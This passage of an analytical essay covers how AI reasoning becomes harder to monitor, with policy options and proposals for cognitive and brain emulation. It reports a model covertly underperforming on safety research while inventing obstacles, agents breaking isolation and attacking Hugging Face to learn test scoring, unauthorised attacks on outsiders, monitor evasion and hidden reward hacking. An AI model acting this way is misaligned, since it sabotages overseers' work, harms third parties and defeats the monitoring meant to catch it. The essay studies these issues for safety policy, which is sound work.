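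Depth also doesn't show how much a model can do with its layers. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measured this directly by having models answer questions from 43 benchmarks without writing any reasoning. GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, correctly answered about half of the questions that take people roughly three minutes. That time has doubled about once a year since 2019. At that rate, it would reach 24 minutes three years after GPT-5.5, but nobody knows whether the trend will last.

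In Astra's system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks, OpenAI acknowledged "a substantial decrease" in monitorability, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to put incriminating information in its chain of thought. When researchers told Astra to evade OpenAI's monitors, it sometimes succeeded, though probably only on tasks that need little reasoning.

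Astra also has far more control over how it writes its reasoning. OpenAI measures this by asking models to change how they write their reasoning and counting how often they comply. In early 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported rates between 0.1% and 15.4% for leading models and presented these low rates as good news. A model that can't change its reasoning on request probably can't make it look acceptable to a monitor either. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* gives Astra's rate as 60.9% for reasoning of about 1,000 tokens.

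In several other safety tests, OpenAI found that Astra resisted attempted misuse better than Sol, took fewer destructive actions in simulated office work and kept more reliably to what it had permission to do. But AISI found that in simulated hacking tasks, Astra went on to attack outsiders whom the task didn't cover more often than Sol did.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Changed its written reasoning when told to | 16.1% | 60.9% |
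| Serious misbehaviour flagged in over 54,000 simulated coding tasks | – | about half as often as Sol |
| Completed an unauthorised simulated attack (AISI) | 6.3% | 29.2% |

AISI's figure for Astra fell substantially when the instructions prohibited anything not listed, so part of the problem was how Astra interpreted vague instructions.

The drop in flags also needs careful interpretation, because the number of flags depends on both how often a model misbehaves and how often the monitor notices. If Sol misbehaved in 100 tasks and the monitor caught 80% of them, it would raise 80 flags. Astra would raise 40 if it misbehaved in 50 tasks and the monitor still caught 80%, or if it misbehaved in 100 and the monitor caught only 40%. A model with less readable reasoning can therefore look better behaved, at least where the monitor relies on the chain of thought. Tests that score what the model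 did, such as whether it deleted data, don't have this weakness, and OpenAI reports improvements on those as well.

Later in the year, OpenAI staff noticed that when they asked Astra for help with safety research, it abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that didn't exist. The blogger thezvi quotes the company's account in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. In a follow-up test, researchers gave Astra matched coding tasks, described either as safety research or as work on making AI more capable. Astra met about 10% of the hidden criteria on the tasks described as safety research and about 16% on the others. Its chain of thought usually contained no obvious decision to do less, and the monitors didn't flag the behaviour as misaligned.

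One of the OpenAI researchers said they had no evidence that Astra was doing this strategically. He thought it more likely that the model found the tasks dubious and didn't want to refuse openly. People discovered the problem from the quality of the work, and the chain of thought rarely explained it.

### Did the loops cause the decline?

Outsiders can't switch off Astra's loops, if it has any, to see what changes. Machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka, who explains the design in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (2026), doubts that loops are the reason Astra writes out less reasoning. He thinks better models make fewer mistakes, backtrack less often and so need to write less. 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra*, a Chinese translation of the article, summarises his example. GPT-5.6 Luna needed 80% more tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol to perform about as well, yet nobody concluded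 that Sol was harder to interpret.

This explains the shorter reasoning well, but it is a weaker explanation for the system card's finding, quoted by The Stack, that Astra was less monitorable than Sol at most output lengths. If brevity were the whole explanation, the two models should have been about equally monitorable when their outputs were the same length. Perhaps Astra works out the easy parts internally and writes down only the rest, but that would already be a form of latent reasoning, whether or not it uses loops.

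*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) tested the effect of loops using ByteDance's small Ouro models, in which anyone can change the number of loops. In five of the eight tasks, the researchers put the right answer into the question as the user's guess. A second model then checked the chain of thought for any mention of relying on the guess.

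A model sometimes gets the answer right without help, so the score has to allow for that. Suppose it is right 40% of the time without the guess and 80% of the time with it. Then at least half of its right answers with the guess must be due to the guess. If the monitor finds an admission in 30% of those right answers, the score is 0.3/0.5, or 60%. The score can't go above 100%.

The researchers ran the models with four loops, which is the default, and with six and eight. They also added instructions that discouraged the model from mentioning the guess. With those instructions, the smaller Ouro model's scores fell on three of the tasks as the loops increased:

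| Task | Four loops | Eight loops |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |

Scores on the other five tasks stayed about the same. The models mostly solved about as many problems with eight loops as with four, so the extra loops didn't simply stop the models from working.

Wang and colleagues also compared looped models with ordinary ones of similar size or depth and found no sign that looped models were less monitorable in general. This comparison was less controlled because the models came from different developers and were trained differently. Loops can therefore make reasoning less readable in some circumstances, but a company that uses them doesn't necessarily end up with a less readable model than its rivals have. All the looped models were also tiny compared with Astra.

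OpenAI published its own study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), on 10 November. Pachocki and a team of researchers tracked two abilities that make a model harder to monitor. The first, reasoning without writing, improved with better pretraining and some changes to the architecture. The second, controlling its chain of thought, could increase with reinforcement learning and with training on text written by other models. They concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their chain of thought as they become more intelligent.

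Pachocki and his colleagues call both abilities imperfect stand-ins for monitorability. A model doesn't necessarily use an ability it has, and in some of OpenAI's tests, the models with more control over their reasoning were no better at getting past monitors.

The finding on pretraining may matter most for the competition argument. Researchers measure the quality of a pretrained model by its perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts new text better. A model that typically gives the correct next token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models with lower perplexity can do more without writing out their reasoning.

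Every developer tries to lower perplexity, because that is the goal of pretraining. If the relationship holds, reasoning becomes a little less readable with each better model, even if nobody adds a loop. To prevent this, a company would have to limit its pretraining, or use a smaller model and accept the monitorability tax. Either would be a much bigger sacrifice than leaving out one feature of the architecture.

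However, some of the loss comes from avoidable training choices. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the safety card for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which describes a small training run, not part of any product, that put pressure on the chain of thought itself. During the run, the share of reward hacks (tricks that earn a reward without doing the job) that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Signs of reward hacking in its solutions increased by about a quarter, while words associated with hacking became less than half as common in its reasoning.

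In a similar run where the chain of thought was hidden from training, the model mentioned its hacks about as often at the end as at the start. Google's run shows the effect of one training method, not how readable Argon's own reasoning is. But it suggests that developers can avoid some of the loss by not basing rewards on the chain of thought, apparently without making the product worse.

They may also be able to reverse some of it. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, added a training stage that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own answer. Monitorability improved in all three test models, whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, for example because earlier training had compressed it. Nobody has shown that this would work on a model as capable as Astra, or how much it would reduce performance.

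### Why customers had little reason to object

OpenAI released Astra despite the decline in monitorability, and customers used it. Raschka called it probably the best model he had used. On 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. According to its system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model did worse again on some tests of chain-of-thought monitoring. OpenAI charges developers 20% less per token for it than for GPT-6 Astra, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

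Most customers lost little that they could see, because OpenAI generally shows them only a summary of the chain of thought. OpenAI's safety staff rely on the original, and through them so does everyone whom a misbehaving model might harm. So v, the value of readable reasoning, was small for the buyers, as the third premise of the competition argument requires for a human tie to disappear.

The loss of readability was significant for OpenAI, which says preserving monitorability is a core goal of its research. The company added monitoring to every outside use of Astra that involves tools, at what it calls a "significant compute cost". It evidently thought it could make up for some of the lost readability by watching the model more closely.

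The case is weaker evidence for the first premise, that the tie reduces performance. Astra is much more capable than Sol. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, Raschka reports scores of 99.9% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol. But the two models may differ in size, training data and reinforcement learning as well as in architecture, so the scores don't show how much of the gap, if any, comes from loops.

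A proper test would be to train two models, one with loops and one without, on the same data with the same amount of compute, then compare their ability and monitorability. OpenAI may have done this privately, but no such comparison for Astra is public. If loops account for only a little of Astra's performance, OpenAI could have left them out without falling behind its rivals. If they account for a lot, a rival that refuses to use them will have to match that performance another way.

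## Attempts to agree on keeping AI reasoning readable

A developer that gives up some performance to keep its models' reasoning readable may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. That risk would be much smaller if its rivals did the same. Since July 2025, people inside and outside the leading laboratories have proposed ways to get all of these laboratories to do so.

### Researchers from rival laboratories sign one paper

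*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) warned that developers could easily lose the ability to read their models' reasoning. Of the 41 authors, 11 worked at Google DeepMind, six at OpenAI, including Jakub Pachocki, and five at Anthropic. They signed as individuals, so the paper did not commit their companies to anything.

The paper listed latent reasoning and rewards for the reasoning text itself among the threats to readable reasoning. It said that even pressure on the final answer can affect the reasoning, because the same network writes both. In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak said that a move to new architectures was probably the most worrying threat.

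"Chain of Thought Monitorability: A New and Fragile Opportunity for AI Safety" asked developers to create standard tests of how well a model's reasoning can be monitored, publish the results in their system cards, and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. For example, if a model became less readable during training, its developer might go back to an earlier version. A developer that released a model without readable reasoning might explain the decision in the system card.

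None of these requests rules out an unreadable model. The authors worried that a firm commitment could hinder better safety methods, such as training that corrects the reasoning directly. They also declined to recommend showing chains of thought to users, because developers embarrassed by them might train models to write nicer ones.

### "All else equal"

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, went further in January 2026. Its brief *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends that developers, "all else equal", prefer architectures that need written reasoning for long chains of steps. The preference would last until researchers have other methods that give as much insight into a model. The brief adds that other considerations may override its recommendations.

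Developers usually consider a new architecture because they expect it to produce a better or cheaper model, so all else usually isn't equal. In the brief's one example of a sacrifice, a developer might turn down a change that would make a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much harder to read. The brief doesn't cover a large gain in ability with a moderate loss of readability, or specify who should judge the size of each. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra seven months later, and could claim to have followed the brief whatever Astra's architecture turns out to be.

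### A game with two developers

Four months before the Forum's brief, Delaney, Guest and Araujo, in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, had described the underlying problem. Everyone might benefit if all developers kept their models readable, but each may stop doing so for fear that the others will outcompete it. A game with two developers and invented payoffs shows how this works:

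| | Rival keeps readable reasoning | Rival drops it |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer keeps it** | 10 (rival gets 10) | 6 (rival gets 12) |
| **Developer drops it** | 12 (rival gets 6) | 8 (rival gets 8) |

The developer does better by dropping readable reasoning whatever its rival does. It gets 12 instead of 10 if the rival keeps readable reasoning, and 8 instead of 6 if the rival drops it. Both therefore drop it and get 8, although each would get 10 if both kept it. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Trust doesn't solve it, because even a developer that is certain its rival will keep readable reasoning does better by dropping its own.

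If the 12 is lowered to 9, a developer whose rival keeps readable reasoning gets 10 by doing the same and 9 by dropping it, so neither wants to drop it first. But if the rival drops it, the developer still does better by dropping it too, getting 8 instead of 6. Restraint is now stable if each developer trusts the other enough. If q is the probability that the rival will keep readable reasoning, keeping it is worth 10q + 6(1 − q) and dropping it is worth 9q + 8(1 − q). Keeping it is better when q is above two thirds.

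Nobody knows how tempting it is for developers to give up readable reasoning. Delaney and colleagues use "monitorability tax" to mean everything a developer gives up by keeping its AI's reasoning readable, and compare it with the benefit to society. Companies might handle a small tax through voluntary agreements, but a larger one might require a national law, or an international agreement if governments feared that development would move abroad.

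In *On keeping chains of thought monitorable*, one co-author describes an informal poll of technical AI safety people. Their median guess was that reasoning without text would be ten times as efficient as reasoning with it by the time AGI arrives, though the answers varied enormously. The co-author suspects that restraint will fail if the advantage is more than about threefold. If both guesses are right, an agreement would only delay the switch to reasoning without text. The delay might also make the switch more dangerous, because developers would suddenly apply huge amounts of computing to architectures they had avoided, and AI abilities could jump. The co-author still leans towards trying to reach an agreement.

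### Changing the payoffs

Anything that makes readable reasoning cheaper directly reduces the 12. Bakker and Anwar's extra training stage made reasoning more informative in small tests, and it would reduce the 12 if it also worked on the largest models.

Liability can remove the need for developers to trust each other. Suppose that developers who drop readable reasoning lose an average of 3 points to damages, whatever their rivals do. The payoffs for dropping it fall from 12 to 9 and from 8 to 5, so keeping it is better in both columns, by 10 to 9 and by 6 to 5. Any expected penalty above 2 has this effect. But in practice, a court would have to decide that unreadable reasoning had contributed to the harm, which is hard to prove when there is no record of the reasoning.

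Disclosure shortens the time in which a developer can profit from moving first. Suppose its rival finds out and follows after a quarter of the period the payoffs cover. The first mover gets 12 for that quarter and 8 for the rest, an average of 9, which turns the first game into the second. The rival also loses less by waiting, because it gets 6 for only a quarter of the period and averages 7.5. With these numbers, keeping readable reasoning is the better choice if q is above one third.

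This calculation assumes the rival can catch up, but an early lead might be permanent if AI systems come to do most of the research that improves them.

Verification gives each developer a reason to believe what the others disclose, which raises q. It also helps prevent false alarms, which matter in the second game because a developer that wrongly believes its rival has dropped readable reasoning will drop it too.

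### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated and found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The main aim seems to have been to find out how the test was scored.

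*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that OpenAI has said its chain-of-thought monitoring would probably have caught the agents if it had been running. The company now requires monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

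The incident showed OpenAI that misbehaving agents could harm the company as well as outsiders. Suppose that in the game, readable reasoning is worth 3 extra points to any developer that has it, because it prevents such disasters. A developer then gets 13 points for keeping it and 12 for dropping it if the rival keeps it, and 9 for keeping it and 8 for dropping it if the rival doesn't, so each developer would keep it out of self-interest, without any agreement.

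However, the incident is stronger evidence for monitoring than for readable reasoning. A monitor with access only to the agents' actions might also have detected an attack on another company. OpenAI's claim is about a system that wasn't running, so nobody can check it against what happened.

OpenAI also released Astra, which is harder to monitor than Sol, less than two months after the attack. It had probably settled Astra's design by the time of the attack, since it was already assessing the model's hacking abilities in early August. The models it designs after the attack will be better evidence of how much it values readable reasoning.

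### Reactions to Astra

Semafor reported that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote that Astra seemed able to solve hard competition mathematics "entirely in its head" and called this extremely concerning. TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) reports that both he and Pachocki had signed the 2025 paper. OpenAI had done much of what that paper asked by testing Astra's monitorability and publishing the decline. The paper left it to the developer to decide whether to release a model.

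Critics feared that other companies would follow OpenAI and go further, according to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who also signed the 2025 paper, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard. He said it would need "thoughtful technical specifications" as well as political will.

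Pachocki wanted to prevent confused reporting from setting off "a race into unmonitorability". This makes sense in the second game, where a mistaken belief about a rival can start a race. In the first game, rivals would drop readable reasoning whatever they read in the news. *Astra is hard to monitor* also warns that a race could start because people believe OpenAI is already in one. An independently verified description of Astra's architecture would have calmed these fears better than Pachocki's assurances.

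In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) admitted that OpenAI's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring was "progressively diminishing". One reason is that models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems. OpenAI has to supervise those messages, which makes it harder to keep its rule against supervising the reasoning.

He also described the competitive pressure. OpenAI directs its research towards AI that improves itself because he believes it can't stay at the frontier any other way. He doesn't claim that greatly speeding up research is the right collective choice. He called for international coordination and for compulsory safety standards that auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce.

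In a letter cited by Davies and Bearman, Senator Chris Van Hollen pressed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the claims made for the new model and called for an assessment of its risks. Senator Blumenthal (2026) complained to Altman that Astra was "even less auditable and more prone to deception", and his office called for mandatory independent audits. The letters couldn't force OpenAI to change anything, but a bill Blumenthal had introduced with Senator Josh Hawley would require developers to send information about advanced systems to the Department of Energy before deploying them.

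OpenAI has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Signatories must send the EU's AI Office a report on a model's tests and safeguards by the time they release the model. According to TNW, the report must include five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. These samples don't reveal reasoning that the model never wrote down. The duty TNW describes is only to report, so a developer could report a decline in monitorability and release the model anyway.

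### Five indicators and an audit

Davies and Bearman's report, published in November 2026, proposes five indicators that developers should disclose regularly. They chose these from 21 candidates, which they scored themselves, and they call the exact rankings indicative. They also checked what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already publish. All three companies got the same result on every indicator:

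| Indicator | What developers would disclose | Current disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Outside access | Raw chains of thought and relevant details of the architecture, for qualified outsiders | Partial |
| Naturalness | How easily a person can follow the text, on a scale from 0 to 4 | Partial |
| Faithfulness | How well the text reflects the model's actual reasoning | Partial |
| Detection | The share of harmful behaviour that the monitoring system misses | Partial |
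| Uplift | How much better monitors do with the chain of thought than with actions alone | Full |

Researchers need several tests of faithfulness because reasoning can be misleading in different ways. Besides planting hints, as Anthropic did, they can alter the chain of thought and see whether the answer gets worse, as it should if the model depends on the text. They can also reword it without changing the meaning, and if performance drops, the exact wording may have carried hidden information.

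Uplift is the most useful indicator for deciding how much performance to give up to keep reasoning readable. If monitors do just as well when they see only actions, a developer gains little safety from readable reasoning. But the three companies measure uplift on different tasks and in different ways, so their figures are not directly comparable.

Davies and Bearman expected disclosure to hurt the reputation of any developer whose models' reasoning became less readable, and to show each developer that its rivals were also making sacrifices to preserve readability. Then OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning had become less readable, attracted heavy criticism and released the model anyway. Davies and Bearman conclude that reputational pressure alone "may not be sufficient".

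That seems right, although the evidence is a single case and nobody knows what OpenAI would have released without the prospect of criticism. The criticism also came after OpenAI had paid to train the model, when changing plans was most expensive. Reputational pressure is greatest on the developer that reports the most. A company that never tested its model's monitorability would have had no decline to announce. While disclosure is voluntary, each scandal gives rivals a reason to publish less. Compulsory standard tests would prevent this.

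So far, OpenAI's rivals are still reporting on how readable their models' reasoning is. Davies and Bearman quote Google DeepMind as saying that Gemini 4 Argon is "more challenging" to monitor than the company's past models, though its reasoning remains legible. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 had slightly more control over its chain of thought than an earlier version.

Both companies have also offered outsiders some access. Google DeepMind says it may let them see raw chains of thought when this is proportionate to a specific safety check. Anthropic said in October that it would "generally seek" to share architectural details with outside evaluators if they were highly relevant to a risk assessment, but warned about leaks. Neither offer commits the company to keeping reasoning readable. Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, who signed the 2025 paper as Google DeepMind researchers, have proposed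 preserving transparent architectures through developer commitments or possibly regulation.

### What an agreement would forbid

An agreement could ban certain architectures or set a test that models have to pass. *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, an online discussion from before Astra's release, weighs both options. It opens by proposing a test under which laboratories would use a model internally only if it couldn't carry out sophisticated sabotage without a monitor catching it, even after researchers had done their best to bring out that ability. A laboratory could pass by keeping the model's reasoning text readable or by finding a way to interpret its internal numbers.

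One participant objects that the test comes too late. By then the company has spent a great deal of money on the model, which gives its staff a strong incentive to conclude that it passed, and they will argue about whether the test was fair. The test also covers only the kinds of sabotage that researchers thought of. A ban on certain architectures would rule out those designs before training starts.

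The proposer replies that a design is easier to remove once there is evidence that it does harm. The objector thinks this evidence may take several generations of models to appear if the new design only makes unwritten reasoning improve faster. By then the company may depend on the design.

Another participant notes that a ban on architectures with unlimited opaque serial depth could be mathematically precise. But it wouldn't cover a model with a small, fixed number of loops, as Astra reportedly has. A numerical limit on depth could cover such a model, but negotiators would have to choose the number and revise it as ordinary models grew deeper.

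Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) postpones this decision and starts with disclosure. Companies would regularly report the opaque serial depth of all their general-purpose models that are at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. The reports would include internal prototypes, so outsiders could learn of a worrying design before a company depended on it. Each company would also publish how it weighs performance against monitorability.

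An outside evaluator would verify the reports without needing to see the architecture. Interviewing employees and giving them a way to report false statements might be enough. This would protect trade secrets, but it relies on employees who know about the design and are willing to speak.

### Chinese and open-weight developers

The 2025 paper listed no authors with Chinese employers, and Davies and Bearman analyzed only American developers. An agreement among those developers would leave out DeepSeek and ByteDance, which has already built looped models. In an August 2026 letter published by Senator Warner's office (2026), senators asked whether American oversight of advanced models could push users towards Chinese ones. They were asking about restrictions on access to models, but a burdensome rule on readable reasoning could have the same effect.

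How long American companies could follow such a rule without falling behind depends on their lead. Suppose ordinary progress makes AI three times as efficient each year. A rival that became three times as efficient by dropping readable reasoning would save a year, and one that became ten times as efficient would save about two. American companies with an 18-month lead would stay ahead in the first case but not the second.

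Some of the most capable Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. This makes part of an agreement easy to verify. Outsiders can calculate such a model's opaque serial depth, read its raw chain of thought and run their own tests, as Wang and colleagues did with ByteDance's Ouro models. But outsiders can also retrain the model to hide its reasoning, and the developer can't monitor copies running on other people's computers. An agreement could therefore control what developers release, but not what users do with it afterwards.

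Closed models would need inspection across borders. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns of a substantial risk that some parties would break an agreement for strategic advantage, so governments couldn't rely on goodwill. Redwood's interviews would be much less convincing in a country where employees risked prison for speaking to foreign evaluators. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report, argues that research and policy changes now could reduce the costs and security risks of verification.

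*Policy Options* describes an agreement between the United States and China as difficult but possible if both come to see readable reasoning as essential to safety. Their 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons is an encouraging precedent, but neither country had to give anything up to make it, whereas keeping reasoning readable could require them to give up a lot. A first agreement might therefore cover only shared tests and published results, which would require little of either government and help both learn how large the monitorability tax is.

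## Copies of human thinking: cognitive emulation and brain emulation

An agreement to keep reasoning readable would preserve one human-like feature in models that otherwise work in ways nobody understands. Two other proposals would make the whole system human-like. Cognitive emulation would build AI from parts that do a task in the same steps a person would. Whole brain emulation would copy a particular person's brain into software.

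### Conjecture's proposal

Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) calls for AI systems that are "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". Connor Leahy and two colleagues founded the company in London in 2022.

Conjecture calls any computation that works without anyone knowing how "Magic", which covers most of machine learning and a good deal of human intuition. Developers now mostly make AI systems more capable by adding Magic, since they train a larger network and then find out what it can do. A cognitive emulation would contain as little Magic as possible, and its builders would keep track of where it remained. Conjecture compares this to Rust, a programming language in which programmers have to label any code that lacks the usual memory protections.

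The parts of a cognitive emulation don't have to work like neurons. A system for insurance claims, for example, might use a small language model to find the date and amount in a letter, ordinary code to check them against the policy, and another model to draft the reply. A clerk would take the same steps, and a supervisor could inspect the result of each one.

Conjecture expected cognitive emulation to have two safety benefits. If builders understand the parts, they can keep the system at roughly human ability, whereas users of GPT-3 were still discovering new abilities long after its release. Existing institutions could also cope with such a system, because laws and workplace rules assume that everyone involved has human limits. Conjecture's test was that replacing the people in any organisation with cognitive emulations should not drastically change how the organisation behaves.

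Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023) adds a human in the loop and rules out autonomous agents, so the design has at least two of the three ties to people. Conjecture didn't claim that the system would be safe with a malicious user or without supervision. The company hoped to use it to speed up research on making more powerful AI safe.

Conjecture also accepted the first premise of the competition argument, that tying an AI to human thinking reduces its performance. It called cognitive emulation a slower path to AGI and compared it with the chess computer Deep Blue, which needed a lot of specialised human work and was still far weaker than the self-taught AlphaZero.

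### Would anyone choose it?

Two weeks after the proposal appeared, Orpheus16 and NicholasKees (2023) asked in *Questions about Conjecure's CoEm proposal* whether cognitive emulation could compete with systems that rely on Magic, or would work only if governments banned such systems. They also doubted that understanding a system is enough to predict what it will become. Someone who fully understood a two-year-old's brain could say what the child can do now, but not necessarily what the same person will be able to do at 30.

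In a reply to Orpheus16 and NicholasKees's post, Leahy said Conjecture would publish answers within a couple of weeks. A reader later asked whether the company still planned to, and the thread shows no reply. But Conjecture's later publications address both parts of the question about competition.

In *2 Years*, Leahy (2024) argued that businesses want reliability more than brilliance. He said a cognitive emulation might write worse poetry than GPT-4 but, if told to do ten simple tasks in order, would do all ten every time. He described this as the AI that businesses "actually want to buy" and said Conjecture was already working with its first enterprise customers.

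Reliability matters more as tasks get longer. If a system gets each step right 95% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it completes ten steps 60% of the time and 50 steps only 8% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it completes 50 steps 95% of the time. A firm that processes invoices might well prefer the second system even if it was slower and less versatile. For that firm, the tie's benefits would outweigh its drawbacks, so the third premise of the competition argument would be false.

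Leahy claimed perfect accuracy on the basic steps but published no test results with the claim. The advantage also depends on opaque models remaining unreliable. OpenAI's agents already finish some tasks that would take a person several hours, though often with human help. An opaque model that corrects its own mistakes can finish a long task without getting every step right the first time.

The chess example is also problematic because strong players can explain only some of their moves. Much of their skill is intuition about which moves deserve attention, which they acquired over thousands of games and can't put into words. A program that was good at chess for the same reasons would need something similar, and that would be Magic by Conjecture's own definition. AI researchers tried for decades to write expert knowledge down as rules, and in most fields they got much further once they let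 networks learn it from data. Cognitive emulation therefore suits work that already comes with written instructions better than work that relies on judgement.

Conjecture addressed coordination in December 2024 in *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (Leahy and Alfour, 2024). The roadmap assumes "the sensible choice to not go straight for ASI" (artificial superintelligence) and refers readers to a policy plan for preventing ASI. Cognitive emulation doesn't have to beat superintelligence if nobody is allowed to build it. The roadmap in effect relies on the fourth premise being false, because a ban on building superintelligence would bind all serious rivals.

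### Copies without the limits

Even a cognitive emulation that worked might not stay within human limits. In a 2023 interview with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, Leahy said he expected that changing some variables would easily make one superhumanly intelligent, and that it would then no longer be safe. A rival who obtained the design could do this. Rivals wouldn't need to steal the design if news that it worked was enough to get them to build their own versions.

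Copying can also take a system past human limits without changing its design, as with Cohen's fast imitators. The laws that Conjecture hoped to rely on weren't written for a workforce of a thousand copies, each thinking a thousand times faster than a person. The company's test of replacing people would work only if the replacements also stayed roughly at human speed and numbers, which would remove most of the reason to buy them.

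Leahy's plan was to keep the technology secure with governments' help, use it to produce a lot of wealth, and offer other developers a share if they agreed not to build AGI. The share would have to be worth more to each developer than what it expected to gain from building AGI, and somebody would have to check that those who accepted kept their promise.

### What Conjecture built

Leahy and Alfour divided their roadmap into five phases, with cognitive emulation as the last. The first two produced Tactics, an online platform for building programs that use language models, and CTAC, a programming language for writing them.

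For the third phase, combining many small programs into a large system, they took inspiration from Voyager, a research project in which GPT-4 learned to play Minecraft. Voyager saved each new skill as a short piece of code and reused it in later skills. A person can read, test or delete such a skill, which nobody can do with knowledge spread through a neural network.

Voyager's skills also show that a system made of readable parts can be hard to understand as a whole. Some skills had clear purposes, such as crafting a chest, but others had names like "mineFiveCoalOresV2.js", and a library with thousands of those would be hard to check. Leahy and Alfour saw preventing this as the central problem of the third phase. The fourth phase would have included training a language model on patterns without facts, so that its builders could add facts one at a time and see what the model learned from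 each. Leahy and Alfour said this was too expensive for them.

Conjecture's product page *Tactics* calls the platform "the foundation of Cognitive Emulation" and advertises for partners. The company doesn't appear to have got much further than that foundation. In March 2026, Leahy announced that Conjecture was closing. He moved to ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, and according to ControlAI's *Connor Leahy*, he now concentrates on policy.

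Start-ups close for many reasons, and Conjecture had only about 20 staff in early 2024, so its closure is weak evidence of how a well-funded cognitive emulation would perform. But no larger developer took up the whole design. Leahy's move to policy is consistent with the roadmap's assumption that the design needs a ban on superintelligence to protect it.

### What brain emulation requires

Whole brain emulation is human-like because it copies a person's brain, and the result could be as opaque as the brain itself. A cognitive emulation, by contrast, is supposed to be safe because its builders understand its parts. If people trusted a brain emulation, it would be because they trusted the person whose brain it copied and the accuracy of the copy.

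Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom described three stages in *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008):

1. Scanning. Technicians preserve a brain, cut it into extremely thin slices and photograph them under a microscope.
2. Translation. Software traces the neurons and their connections (synapses), and works out how each one behaves.
3. Simulation. A computer runs the resulting model, connected to a real or simulated body.

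Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that emulating a human brain would take about 10¹⁸ operations a second if a fairly simple model of each neuron was enough. The largest supercomputers can now do that. If the model had to include each neuron's electrical behaviour in detail, the emulation would take about 10,000 times as many operations.

The second stage is probably the hardest. For example, researchers published the wiring of *C. elegans*, a small worm with 302 neurons, in 1986, but nobody has yet produced a complete emulation that behaves and learns like the living animal. A wiring diagram doesn't show how strong each connection is or how it changes with experience.

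Scanning has advanced faster. In October 2024 the FlyWire research consortium published a wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. Philip Shiu and colleagues built a simple model from it that correctly predicted which neurons respond to sugar and help start feeding. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems showed a version of the model controlling a simulated fly's body. Eon had chosen by hand which of the brain's output neurons would steer the body, and separate software produced the leg movements, so the demonstration fell well short of a complete copy of a fly.

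The most detailed work on mammals covers only small pieces of the brain. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, containing about half a billion synapses, along with recordings of many of the neurons' activity while the mouse was alive. Such recordings help with translation because researchers can check a model's behaviour against them. A whole mouse brain is several hundred times larger than the sample, and a human brain is more than a million times larger.

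### Hanson's economy of copies

In *The Age of Em* (2016), Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, asks what would happen if brain emulation became cheap before anyone had built other AI as capable as people. He calls the emulated people ems and uses ordinary economics to work out how they might live.

An employer who finds an excellent engineer among brain emulations, or "ems", can make a thousand more copies of her. Copying continues as long as an em earns more than it costs to run, so wages fall until they barely cover hardware, energy and other running costs. Hanson expects most ems to be copies of a few hundred people, selected for being clever, hard-working and willing to live this way. A typical em might think a thousand times faster than a person.

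Hanson still expects ems to be recognisably human, with friends, lovers, jokes and a need for rest. The brain is tangled and did not evolve to be easy to edit. Engineers could copy it and make small adjustments, but they wouldn't understand it well enough to remove its need for company while keeping its skill at engineering. At first, competition can therefore select only among whole people.

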